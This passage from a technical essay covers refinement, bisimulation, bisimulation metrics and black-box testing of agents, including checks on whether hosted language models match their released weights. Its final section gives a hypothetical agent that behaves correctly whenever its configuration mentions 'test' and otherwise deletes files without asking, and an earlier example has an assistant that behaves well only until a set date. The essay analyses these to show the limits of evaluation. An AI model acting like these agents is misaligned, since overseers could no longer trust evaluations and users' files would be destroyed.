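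For example, suppose an abstract model merges the two states of the deletion assistant P, so that the model can answer y with either delete or noop at any time. The model violates the rule "delete only on y directly after r", because it can delete a file when the first input is y. P cannot reproduce this run, so the method excludes it by splitting the merged state according to whether the latest input was r. This restores p0 and p1, and the refined model satisfies the rule.

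Lăcrămioara Aştefănoaei and Frank de Boer apply one-way refinement to agent programming. They use an abstract language, BUnity, to specify what an agent may do, and a more concrete one, BUpL, to program when it does so. For example, a specification might let an agent move any block that has nothing on top of it, while the program moves the blocks in an order that builds a tower. The program refines the specification if every trace of the program is also a trace of the specification. Simulation is a convenient way to prove refinement because it compares single steps. If the specification is deterministic, a simulation exists whenever refinement holds. They also consider refinement between fair runs, which excludes runs in which an agent forever ignores an action it could take. Fairness rules out some kinds of inactivity, but only for actions the program makes available.

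The direction of a simulation is easy to overlook. *µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) presents a communication protocol for small devices with four kinds of message, and translates conversations into it from FIPA-ACL, an older language with more than twenty. One theorem states that the translations are observationally equivalent to the originals, but the proof shows only that every trace of the original has a counterpart in the translation. A system in which any agent could send any message at any time would also have this property. The proof therefore shows that the new protocol is expressive enough, but not that agents using it will stay within the rules of the original conversation. A later theorem describes the result more accurately as "trace-simulation completeness".

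### How a verified compiler gets equal behaviour

CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a Coq proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. A single assignment such as x = y + z may become several machine instructions. Most of the proof uses simulation from source to machine code, showing for each source step the machine steps that carry it out. The opposite direction would be harder because it would require explaining every machine state in terms of the source program, including states halfway through an assignment.

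On its own, this *forward simulation* proves only that the compiled program can do what the source program does. The compiled program might also be able to do other things, just as the hesitant assistant can do things that P cannot.

Because the compiled program is deterministic, it has only one possible run once its inputs are fixed. The simulation shows that this run matches the source program's, so the compiled program has no other run in which it could misbehave. This argument requires a stronger kind of determinism than the one used earlier to compare traces with bisimilarity. The state and the input must also determine the answer, which they don't for the hesitant assistant.

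The proof needs some further conditions:

- An optimisation may remove a source step, so that no target step matches it. To ensure that an endless source run does not correspond to a target program that has stopped, the proof uses a measure that decreases with each unmatched step and cannot decrease forever.
- If the source program has undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array, the theorem promises nothing about what happens from that point on.
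- C leaves the order of some evaluations open. The compiler may choose one, so for these programs the compiled code has one of the permitted behaviours, not all of them.

An agent's control program can fit this pattern if the language model's answers count as inputs, as in O'Connor's agentic machine. A developer who translates such a program into another language could then prove a forward simulation and infer that both versions behave alike for every sequence of answers from the model. If the program itself draws random numbers or depends on which of two tools replies first, those events have to count as inputs too.

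### Why refinement can reveal a secret

A refinement may remove choices that the specification leaves open. This is usually harmless, but the way an implementation makes a choice can reveal information.

Suppose again that two roads lead from the warehouse to L1, and that nobody outside the company should learn whether a shipment is valuable. The specification allows either road for every shipment, so someone who knows only the specification cannot tell from the road whether a shipment is valuable. An implementation then sends valuable shipments along one road and all others along the other. Each of its runs is a run of the specification, so it is a correct refinement, but someone watching the roads now learns which shipments are valuable.

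The problem arises because confidentiality is a property of the whole set of runs rather than of any single run. For each run with a valuable shipment, there must be another with an ordinary shipment that looks the same from outside. Removing runs can therefore break confidentiality, although it can never introduce a forbidden action. Noninterference, which the LLMbda calculus guarantees in a weakened form, is a requirement of this kind.

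Requiring bisimilarity with respect to what the watcher sees would prevent this leak. For a valuable shipment, the specification allows either road but the implementation uses only one, so the two are not bisimilar. Requiring a sound abstraction, as Banihashemi and colleagues define it, would not prevent the leak, because the choice of road affects no high-level fact. One could add the roads to the high-level description, or write a specification that fixes the road regardless of the shipment's value.

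Even an implementation that is bisimilar to its specification can leak information statistically. It might use both roads for both kinds of shipment, but send 99 percent of valuable shipments along one and 99 percent of ordinary ones along the other. Modelled as a transition system without probabilities, it is indistinguishable from one that chooses the road by tossing a fair coin.

### Which specifications a finite agent can meet

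Before trying to refine a specification, it is worth knowing whether any agent could meet it. The essay *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* answers this for specifications that prescribe one output sequence for each input sequence. Its agents are Mealy machines with finitely many states. A function f from input sequences to output sequences is the behaviour of such an agent if and only if it is

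- length-preserving, so that it gives exactly one output for each input,
- prefix-preserving, so that further inputs extend the earlier outputs without changing them, and
- finite-memory, as defined next.

Two input histories are equivalent if f prescribes the same outputs after both, whatever inputs follow. The function has finite memory if there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories.

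One direction of the theorem is straightforward. A machine outputs one symbol at a time and cannot change it afterwards, so its behaviour satisfies the first two conditions. Two histories that lead to the same state are equivalent, so a machine with n states has at most n equivalence classes of histories.

The essay's proof of the other direction uses a machine whose states are the classes. The machine starts in the class of the empty history. From the class of a history u, input i takes it to the class of ui, and it outputs the last symbol of f(ui). The choice of u within the class doesn't matter, because equivalent histories have the same future outputs and remain equivalent after any further input. Induction on the length of the input then shows that the machine computes f.

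Applying this construction to β₀, the behaviour of the deletion assistant, gives P itself. The two classes are the histories that end in r and all other histories. The assistant T has infinitely many states because it stores its entire input history, but its behaviour has the same two classes. The condition therefore concerns how much an agent has to remember, which may be less than it stores.

In the essay's example of a function that is not prefix-preserving, the first output depends on whether the whole input has even or odd length. An agent has to give its first output before it knows this, so more memory would not help. A chatbot required to say in its first reply how many questions the user will ask would have the same problem.

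Another example in the essay needs infinite memory. The agent reads zeros and ones and outputs 1 whenever the number of ones so far is a perfect square. Suppose one history has n² ones and another has m², where n is smaller than m. After 2n + 1 more ones, the first count is (n + 1)², a perfect square. The second is m² + 2n + 1, which is not a perfect square because it lies strictly between m² and (m + 1)². Histories with different square numbers of ones are therefore never equivalent, so there are infinitely many equivalence classes. A finite agent can follow the rule up to some fixed number of ones, but not for all inputs.

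The essay also defines two properties of specifications that allow several outputs, both relative to a set of agents. A specification is *strongly enforceable* if every allowed output sequence comes from some agent in the set, possibly a different agent for each sequence. It is *realizable* if the agents in the set together produce exactly the allowed sequences.

These notions can differ. Suppose that after n inputs, the only allowed output sequence is n − 1 zeros followed by a 1. For each n, some finite agent counts to n and produces this sequence, so the set of all finite agents strongly enforces the specification. But no agent can obey it for every n, because its first output would have to be 1 if one input arrives and 0 if two arrive. The essay attributes this failure to the agents' finite memory, but an agent with infinite memory would also fail because the specification violates prefix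 preservation. Strong enforceability is therefore of little use to someone who has to deploy a single agent without knowing how long it will run.

In the essay's other example, the output after n inputs must contain exactly n/2 ones, rounded down. For n = 20, this allows 184,756 sequences, and no finite set of agents can produce all the allowed sequences for every n. A two-state agent that alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0, meets the specification. Alternating is also the only behaviour that meets it at every length, because the first output must be 0, the second must be 1 to bring the total to one, the third must be 0 to keep it there, and so on. A specification that seems to leave an agent a lot of freedom can therefore determine its behaviour completely when the agent has to commit to each output as it goes.

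## Probabilistic agents and approximate equivalence

Labelled transition systems don't record how likely each step is. An equivalence that compares agents by how often they do something has to match probabilities as well as steps.

### Matching probabilities

Larsen and Skou's probabilistic bisimulation applies to systems in which the environment chooses an action and the system then moves to a random next state. Let Pr(s, a, C) be the probability that action a leads from state s to some state in the set C. An equivalence relation R is a probabilistic bisimulation if, whenever it relates s to t,

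Pr(s, a, C) = Pr(t, a, C)

for every action a and every equivalence class C of R. Two states are probabilistically bisimilar if some such relation relates them.

The definition sums the probabilities over each class because it should not matter which of several equivalent states the system reaches. For example, one assistant might always store a request in slot 1 of its memory, while another picks slot 1 or slot 2 at random and behaves the same way afterwards. Both reach the class of waiting states with probability 1. If the first loses one percent of requests and the second loses two percent, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, so they are not bisimilar.

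If the output is random too, the condition must cover the output and the next state together. For every input i, output o and class C, related states must have the same probability of both giving o and moving into C. Comparing outputs and next states separately is not enough. Suppose a "repeater" outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and then gives the same output forever, while a "switcher" starts the same way but then gives the other output forever. Both start with each output half the time, and both move half the time to a state that always gives 0 and half the time to one that always gives 1. But two outputs are enough to tell the machines apart, because the repeater's first two outputs always match and the switcher's always differ.

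### Environments with rewards

Much of the work on approximate equivalence comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards in an environment modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ for some discount factor γ below 1. The optimal value V* of a state is its highest value under any policy.

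Givan, Dean and Greig adapted bisimulation to MDPs. As defined in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012), it requires related states to have, for each action, the same reward and the same probability of reaching each equivalence class. Partition refinement finds the largest such relation in O(|A||S|³) operations, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The largest relation is the useful one because the identity relation also satisfies the definition but merges no states, as *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out.

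The states of an MDP are states of the environment, and an agent may act differently in two that are bisimilar. Suppose a delivery robot can be in a blue corridor or a green one. In both, turning left completes the delivery and gives a reward of 1, turning right gives no reward, and either action ends the task. The two corridors are bisimilar, but the robot can see the colour of the walls, so its policy may be to turn left in the blue corridor and right in the green one.

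If a policy chooses each action with the same probability in bisimilar environment states, those states have the same expected rewards under that policy. Requiring this of a policy does not lower the best achievable value, because an action that is optimal in one state is optimal in every state bisimilar to it. But the requirement is a condition on the agent, so proving that two environment states are bisimilar does not establish it. Comparing two *agent* states still means comparing the outputs they give for every input history.

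### Equal value without bisimilarity

Mahadevan (2026) notes in *Universal Decision Learners* that two states can have the same optimal value without being bisimilar. Suppose that in one state both available actions give a reward of 1 and end the task, while in another state one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The optimal value is 1 in both states, but an agent that sometimes chooses the wrong action loses reward only in the second.

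Two states can also have the same value even though their rewards arrive at different times. Suppose state u gives a reward of 0.9 immediately, while state v gives nothing at first and 1 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, both have value 0.9. Mahadevan suggests that comparing values under every relevant policy could recover bisimilarity, but this fails if u and v each have only one action, because there is then only one policy and both states have the same value under it.

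### Why exact equality is brittle

Consider an MDP with a single action and four states.

| State | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | G with probability 0.90, otherwise F |
| t | 0 | G with probability 0.88, otherwise F |
| G | 1 | F |
| F | 0 | F |

G is the only state that gives a reward, so it forms its own equivalence class. Since s and t reach it with different probabilities, they are not bisimilar. The result would be the same if the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.10, or 0.90 and 0.8999. Ferns and colleagues object that the probabilities in such models usually come from experiments or estimates, so a small error can make bisimilar states appear non-bisimilar.

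Allowing a fixed tolerance creates another problem: the resulting relation is not transitive, so it does not divide the states into classes. If states count as equivalent when their probabilities differ by at most 0.02, a state with probability 0.90 is equivalent to one with 0.88, and the state with 0.88 is equivalent to one with 0.86, but the states with 0.90 and 0.86 are not equivalent. Ferns and colleagues therefore measure how far apart two states are.

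### The bisimulation metric

In the form now common, the distance between two states x and y is

d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ W(x, y, a) ].

Here r is the reward and W is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions over next states. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines W through couplings. A coupling is a way of drawing the two next states together so that each keeps its own distribution. W is the smallest expected distance between the two next states over all couplings.

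The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, since W depends on it. To compute d, one sets all distances to 0 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates the known result that each application shrinks the gap between any two candidate distance functions to at most γ times its previous size, so the equation has exactly one solution and the procedure converges to it. Like partition refinement, the procedure starts by treating all states as equal and then separates them. Under the solution, two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

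With γ = 0.9, the example works out as follows:

1. G and F differ in reward by 1, and both move to F, so d(G, F) = 1.
2. The cheapest coupling of the next states of s and t sends both to G with probability 0.88 and both to F with probability 0.10. In the remaining 0.02, s goes to G and t goes to F, so W = 0.02 × 1 = 0.02.
3. The states s and t pay the same reward, so d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

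The values of s and t are 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 and 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792, so they also differ by 0.018.

Ferns and colleagues scale the metric differently. They weight the reward term by c_R and the next-state term by c_T, where c_R + c_T ≤ 1, and suggest c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ. With weights 0.1 and 0.9, the distance between s and t is 0.0018. Their bound on the value difference is this distance divided by c_R, which is again 0.018.

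### Bounding the difference in value

For any two states x and y, |V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d(x, y). The proof uses value iteration, which computes V* by starting from V₀ = 0 and setting Vₙ₊₁(x) to the maximum over actions a of r(x, a) + γ E[Vₙ(x′)], where x′ is the next state. Let dₙ be the distance after n applications of the equation for d. We show by induction that |Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(y)| ≤ dₙ(x, y) for all x and y.

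- For n = 0, both sides are 0.
- Suppose the inequality holds for n, and fix an action a. Draw the next states X and Y of x and y from any coupling. The expected values of Vₙ at the two next states differ by at most the expected size of Vₙ(X) − Vₙ(Y), which is at most the expected value of dₙ(X, Y). For the cheapest coupling, this is the Kantorovich distance.
- Adding the difference in rewards shows that the two states' totals for action a differ by at most the bracket in the definition of d. The difference between two maxima is at most the largest difference for any single action, so |Vₙ₊₁(x) − Vₙ₊₁(y)| ≤ dₙ₊₁(x, y).

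As n grows, Vₙ converges to V* and dₙ to d, which proves the bound. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same induction for states from two different MDPs, such as a simulator and the system it imitates.

The bound is exact for s and t but can be very loose. The states u and v have equal value, but their distance is 1.8. Their first rewards differ by 0.9, and u then moves to a state like F while v moves to one like G, which adds 0.9 × 1. The maximum over actions also includes differences in actions that no sensible agent would take.

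The metric can be used to shrink an MDP by merging nearby states. Merging s and t and averaging their probabilities gives a state that reaches G with probability 0.89 and has value 0.801, so the values of s and t each change by 0.009. Ferns and colleagues' theorem on merged states bounds this change by 0.09, and their simpler estimate bounds it by 0.36. Both bounds are loose because they allow for a new error at every step, but here the agent passes through the merged state only once. In experiments on a 25-cell grid, the theorem's bounds were much tighter than the simpler estimate but loosened as γ increased.

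### Other ways to match states

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) describes these metrics as games, much like the game between attacker and defender. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher then picks an action in the other state and a coupling of the next states. The difference in rewards is added to a discounted total, which the challenger tries to maximize and the matcher tries to minimize, and play continues from the two next states. The distance is the total when both play optimally.

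The game also defines a distance without discounting (γ = 1), when the equation for d may not determine one. If two states each give reward 0 and loop back to themselves, the equation reduces to d = d, which any number solves. In the game, the reward difference is 0 at every step, so the distance is 0. If one of the loops instead gives reward 1 at every step, the differences add up without limit and the distance is infinite.

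The "lax" metric lets the matcher use a different action from the challenger's, which the original metric does not allow. Suppose the robot completes its delivery by turning left in one corridor and right in the other. The original distance between the corridors is 1, but the lax distance is 0. A developer who merges these corridors also has to map left in the first to right in the second, because a robot that turns left in both would fail in the second.

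Other metrics compare states under a fixed policy, using its average rewards and transitions. If the policy turns left in the blue corridor and right in the green one, these two bisimilar corridors are at distance 1. Conversely, states that differ only in the results of actions the policy never takes are at distance 0. The agent can still act differently in two states at distance 0. If turning left and turning right both gave a reward of 1, the corridors would be at distance 0 even though the robot turned different ways.

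MICo, by Castro and colleagues, is a fixed-policy metric that draws the two next states independently, so it doesn't require a search for the coupling with the smallest expected distance. In the example, two independent draws from s land in different states with probability 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, so s is at distance 0.162 from itself. The distance between s and t is 0.176, and t is at distance 0.190 from itself, so t is closer to s than to itself. MICo still bounds the difference between two states' values under the policy, because the induction works with any coupling, but bisimilar states can be at a nonzero distance.

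### Learned representations

A robot that learns from camera images can't list its states, so researchers train an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers. They train it so that distances between these lists approximate a bisimulation metric. Images that differ only in irrelevant details, such as a video playing in the background, should get nearly the same encoding.

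Deep bisimulation for control, by Zhang and colleagues, also trains a model that predicts the next encoding. For two images from the robot's experience, it adds the difference in rewards to the discounted distance between the predicted next encodings. It then adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the images' encodings matches this sum. MICo can be used similarly, with sampled next states instead of predictions.

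*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested the method of Zhang and colleagues with two kinds of irrelevant noise. The encoding varied much more with noise that depended on the previous moment's noise, as in a video, than with noise that was independent from moment to moment. The paper attributes this to the prediction model, which had learned to track the correlated noise. The exact metric would put two states at distance 0 if they differed only in such noise, so the problem is in the learning method. An alternative in the same paper, based on skill learning without a prediction model, ignored correlated noise better than independent noise.

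The paper's other objection is that bisimulation depends on the reward, which is a problem for the exact metric too. If every reward is 0, all states are at distance 0. If the reward leaves out something that matters, such as whether a customer's file still exists, the metric can treat states with and without the file as equivalent.

It is harder to establish whether these agents perform well because of metric learning. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compare five recent methods in environments with distractions. They observe that earlier evaluations focused on the agent's final rewards, which leaves it unclear how good the learned metric is and what caused any improvement. Other objectives usually help train the encoder, so a better score may come from those objectives instead. They therefore add a test in which only the metric objective trains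 the encoder.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* relates whole histories instead of single observations and reports representations that are robust to distractors. This robustness doesn't prove approximate equivalence. The value bound holds for the exact metric. If a learned distance can be too small by up to δ, the difference in value can exceed that distance by up to δ, and a high score isn't enough to determine δ.

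### Test environments and interfaces

Bisimulation can also simplify the simulated environments in which developers test agents before deployment. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how much a simulation can leave out without any agent being able to notice. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds a brain the signals it would get from a real body, and the brain can't tell the difference.

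An agent's *interface* gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. An outcome is whatever reaches the agent, such as an observation and a reward. The interface does not specify how the environment produces these outcomes. A *transducer* is a probabilistic Mealy machine that acts as the environment, taking the agent's actions as inputs and producing outcomes. It has a set of memory states and a starting distribution over them, and for each state and action it gives the joint probability of the outcome and the next state.

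If outcomes never depend on future actions, some transducer generates the interface, because the whole history can serve as the state. The transducer usually needs to remember far less. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging bisimilar states leaves the interface unchanged. Their definition, as printed, compares outcomes and next states separately, which would wrongly merge the repeater with the switcher, but their proof compares them jointly.

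In one of their examples, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. The deck has 13! orders, or about 6.2 billion. Suppose six cards are black and seven are red. Two orders are bisimilar exactly when they have the same colour pattern, because moving the cards to the bottom one by one reveals the whole pattern. The simulation therefore needs 1,716 states, one for each pattern, instead of 6.2 billion.

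### Why no agent can notice the reduction

Suppose the agent chooses each action at random in a way that depends on the history so far. The probability of a complete history is then a product with two factors for each step:

- the probability that the agent chooses this action, given the earlier history
- the probability of this outcome, given the earlier history and the action

The first factor depends only on the agent and the second only on the interface. The original and reduced environments have the same interface, so every history has the same probability in both. This holds for every agent, regardless of its intelligence or memory, because no strategy for choosing actions changes the second factor. The agent plays the same role as the context in contextual equivalence.

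The argument assumes that the agent learns about the environment only through the interface. An agent that can read the simulator's memory or measure its response time has a wider interface and may notice the change. The theorem compares the reduced simulation with the original, not with the real world. If the original has an unrealistic detail that reveals to the agent that it is being tested, the reduced version has that detail too.

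Reduction can also remove facts that the evaluator cares about. If a robot can't see whether it has damaged something behind it, the reduced environment may merge the states with and without damage. To prevent this, the evaluator can include the damage in the outcomes before reducing the environment, then hide it from the agent during the test.

### Efficiency and interpretability

A simulation with fewer states is not always easier to learn from. Rosas and colleagues use *predictive* models to study what an agent could know. The states of these models contain no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides. A model whose state is the deck order is not predictive, because the order fixes the colours of cards the robot has not yet seen.

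The *ε-transducer* is the smallest predictive model. Its states are classes of histories, and two histories are in the same class if they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under all future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging the bisimilar states of any predictive model yields the ε-transducer. For example, an agent might keep a probability for each hidden state of the environment and update these beliefs after each outcome. Merging equivalent beliefs gives the ε-transducer, whichever model of the hidden states the agent started with. The ε-transducer therefore describes everything an agent can learn through the interface that helps it predict outcomes.

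For the deck, the paper suggests counting the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. These counts aren't quite enough, because the first card returns to the top after 13 moves, so the robot also needs to remember the order of the colours. The ε-transducer has 3,431 states, 1,716 for full knowledge of the pattern and 1,715 for partial knowledge. It is twice as large as the reduced deck, but it shows what the robot can know at each point. For some finite environments, the ε-transducer has infinitely many states.

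Bisimulation does not always find the smallest simulation. Suppose one state always outputs 0, another always outputs 1, and a third behaves like one of these two, selected by a single coin toss. No two of the three are bisimilar, but the third is redundant, since a simulation could choose one of the first two at random instead. The deck has no such redundancy, so no transducer with fewer than 1,716 states can generate its interface.

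Removing all redundancy of this kind can require *generalised* transducers, which may assign a state a negative "probability". For example, a machine might be in one state with weight 1.2 and in another with weight −0.2. The outcome probabilities are still correct, but nobody can sample a sequence of states or say what state the environment was in when the agent did something harmful. Rosas and colleagues identify this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

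An evaluator who wants to trace a harmful outcome back to its causes may prefer a *reversible* transducer, which can also run backwards from a given state. The shuffle makes the deck irreversible. The deck would be reversible if the robot could move the bottom card to the top instead of shuffling it.

All these reductions preserve the interface exactly. Merging states that are only close in a bisimulation metric would shrink the simulation further, but it would also change the interface. If s and t were merged, the agent would reach G with probability 0.89 from either, and it could detect the change statistically if it could restart the simulation often enough. Metrics based only on rewards can cause a more obvious change. They assign distance 0 to two scenes with different backgrounds if the background never affects the reward, but an agent with a camera would immediately see that the background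 was missing.

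## What tests from outside can establish

A developer who has the transition tables of two machines can compute whether they are equivalent, but a customer or an outside auditor usually has only the agent's answers. What a tester can conclude from those answers depends on what they already know about the agent, especially the size of its memory.

### How soon two machines must differ

If two deterministic machines with n and m states ever behave differently, they give different outputs on some history of at most n + m − 1 inputs. The earlier argument about P and the faulty machine Q* works for machines of any size. Partition refinement can stop as soon as a round changes nothing, as *Minimization of Automata* (2010) explains, and at most n + m − 1 rounds can add a block.

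For P and Q*, which have two and three states, the bound is four inputs, though r, r, n already exposes the fault. Other machines of the same sizes need all four inputs to be told apart. For example, one machine might alternate between ask and noop whatever it receives, while another repeats the cycle ask, noop, ask. Both start with ask, noop, ask, and they first differ on the fourth input, when the first machine gives noop and the second gives ask.

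*Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives a bound of n + m − 2 inputs for acceptors with n and m states, machines that only accept or reject a finished input sequence. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves this bound by the same kind of refinement. Acceptors need one input fewer than Mealy machines because they can already differ on the empty sequence, to which a Mealy machine gives no output. A cruder argument, which follows pairs of states, one from each machine, gives a bound of about n × m. For two control programs with a thousand states each, the refinement argument reduces the bound from about a million inputs to about two thousand. Demaine and colleagues note that the bound for nondeterministic acceptors is exponential in the numbers of states.

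### Testing an unknown machine

A short distinguishing history is easy to compute from the tables, but a tester without them has to find it by experiment. Suppose a supplier delivers a machine M that should behave like P. The tester knows that M is deterministic and has at most three states, and can restart it before each test. For an agent with persistent memory, restarting includes restoring its files. Running all 81 histories of length four would show whether M is equivalent to P, but the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow devised independently, needs only 15 tests.

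Each test in this method starts with a history that leads to a known state of P, continues with some arbitrary inputs, and ends with an input that tells P's states apart. The empty history leads to p0 and r leads to p1, while y gets noop in p0 and delete in p1. With up to two arbitrary inputs in the middle, and leaving out tests that are only the beginning of longer ones, the tests are

- r, then any two inputs, then y (nine tests), and
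- y or n, then any input, then y (six tests).

Q* fails the test r, r, n, y at the third input.

If M passes all 15 tests, the results give a bisimulation between M and P. A history is short if it is empty, is r, or adds one input to either of these. Short histories lead to every state that M can reach. The empty history and r lead to different states, because M responds to y differently after each. M has at most one other state, and if M can reach it, one input after the empty history or r leads there.

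Let R relate the states that P and M reach after each short history. The tests cover every input from these pairs, so the outputs agree. Suppose M receives an input i after a short history u. M also reaches its new state after some short history v, so it gives the same output for y after u, i as after v. The tests check both outputs against P's, so P's two outputs for y are also the same. Since P gives different outputs for y in p0 and p1, it must be in the same state after both histories. R therefore contains the pair of states that P and M reach after u, i.

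The proof uses the limit of three states only to show that short histories reach every state of M. There are seven short histories, so the same 15 tests also work for a machine with seven states if short histories reach all of them. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The W-method and several related methods detect every fault in a machine whose states all lie within k inputs of a chosen set of histories, and the number of states such a machine can have grows exponentially with k. Three other prominent methods can miss some of these faults.

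### Faults beyond the last test

A tester who can't rule out a larger memory needs many more tests. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests in the W-method as O(|S|²|I|ᵉ⁺¹), where |S| is the number of states in the specification, |I| the number of inputs, and e the number of extra states the implementation may have. For P, the exact number is 5 × 3ᵉ. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional Boolean variable (one bit of memory) can double the number of states.

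| Extra bits of memory | States | Extra states | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 45 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 3,645 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | about 24 million |
| 4 | 32 | 30 | about 10¹⁵ |

No other method can do much better if only the number of states is known. Edward Moore described machines that work like combination locks. Here, such a machine behaves like P unless its first e inputs match a secret sequence, in which case it gives a wrong output on the last of them. It needs e extra states to track the sequence. There are 3ᵉ possible sequences, and each test can try only one, so a complete set has at least 3ᵉ tests.

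Without a bound on the number of states, no finite set of tests is complete. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine can behave like P for N inputs and then answer every y with delete. Software agents have more than enough memory to do this. An assistant that can read the date could behave like P until a certain day without counting inputs, and it would pass every test run before then.

### What a clean record shows

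A statistical test does not need a bound on the number of states. Suppose an agent fails with the same probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value for which this probability equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A thousand clean runs therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a thousand clean runs would be below 5 percent. Within that bound, an agent that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

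Running the same prompts repeatedly gives fewer independent observations than runs. If failure depends only on the prompt, 100 randomly chosen prompts with ten runs each give 100 independent observations. The upper bound is then 3 percent, rather than the 0.3 percent that 1,000 independent observations would give.

The bound also applies only to the pattern of use that the tester sampled. If all three inputs are equally likely, one session in 27 starts with r, r, n, so a thousand random sessions would almost certainly expose Q*. But if only one customer in 10,000 asks twice and then refuses, a thousand sampled sessions will miss the fault about 90 percent of the time. The W-method finds it in 15 tests regardless of how often customers do this.

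*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) proposes a measure of this difference between testers. The paper is about AI imitations of particular people, but the measure works for any two systems. A judge interacts with one of them and says which it is, and the judge's *advantage* is |2 × accuracy − 1|. For P and Q*, a judge limited to two inputs has no advantage, one who sends three random inputs has an advantage of 1/27, and one who sends r, r, n has an advantage of 1. Brunet therefore distinguishes between the average judge and the best one. A developer can estimate the average judge's advantage by sampling conversations, but an attacker's advantage may be closer to the best judge's.

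### Tests of language models

A tester can check whether a language model allows the same continuations after histories that should lead to the same state. For example, a model that acts as P should treat all later messages alike after y, r and after r, r. Keyon Vafa and colleagues applied this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) to transformers trained on directions for New York taxi rides, with the street map as the specification. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but they often accepted different continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection with the same destination. Vafa reported that closing one percent of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

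In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but after further training to predict forces, it did not recover Newton's law of gravitation. This result shows that a high rate of acceptable next steps is weak evidence that a model tracks the right state. The transformer was trained for narrow tasks, so the study doesn't show how well a current assistant keeps track of a conversation.

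A customer may also want to know whether a hosted model is the one its developer released. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared a sample of text from the hosted service with one from a copy that runs the released weights. Their test checks whether texts resemble each other more within each sample than between the samples. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, so it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. They tested 31 services that hosted four Llama models that summer and found that 11 had a different output distribution from the released weights.

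The other 20 services were not necessarily faithful, because a test can miss differences that are small relative to its sample. If one version succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 88 percent, a tester needs about 3,800 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Will Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that tests based only on text were unreliable at detecting subtle substitutions, such as when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

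Different outputs do not always mean different models. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt a thousand times to a Qwen3 model at temperature zero and received 80 distinct completions. The thousand completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the birthplace of the physicist Richard Feynman, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

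The variation came from the batching effect described earlier. When the researchers used numerical routines that give the same result for every batch size, all thousand completions were identical. The prompt, weights and temperature therefore did not include all the state and inputs that determined the answer. The 3/N rule also assumes independent trials, and requests sent in the same busy hour may not be independent because they share server conditions.

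### When an agent can recognise a test

Given the same inputs, the agents discussed so far give the same answers in a test as in real use. But an evaluation may contain cues that real use lacks, such as a particular system prompt. Let H be the finite set of histories in an evaluation, and let z stand for any such cues. Two agents are equivalent *under this evaluation* if every possible record of the evaluation has the same probability for both.

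If two agents choose their actions with the same probabilities for every history in H and every cue that occurs in the evaluation, no analysis of the records can distinguish them, even if the evaluation is repeated. The proof is the earlier argument that no agent can notice a reduced simulation, with the roles reversed.

It follows that an evaluation cannot identify an agent if

- the evaluation covers only some of the histories that can occur,
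- the agent can respond to cues that accompany the evaluation, and
- the possible agents include two that agree throughout the evaluation and differ elsewhere.

For example, one agent might be P, while the other behaves like P if its configuration file contains the word "test" and otherwise deletes files without asking. If the configuration file in every evaluation contains that word, both agents get perfect scores.

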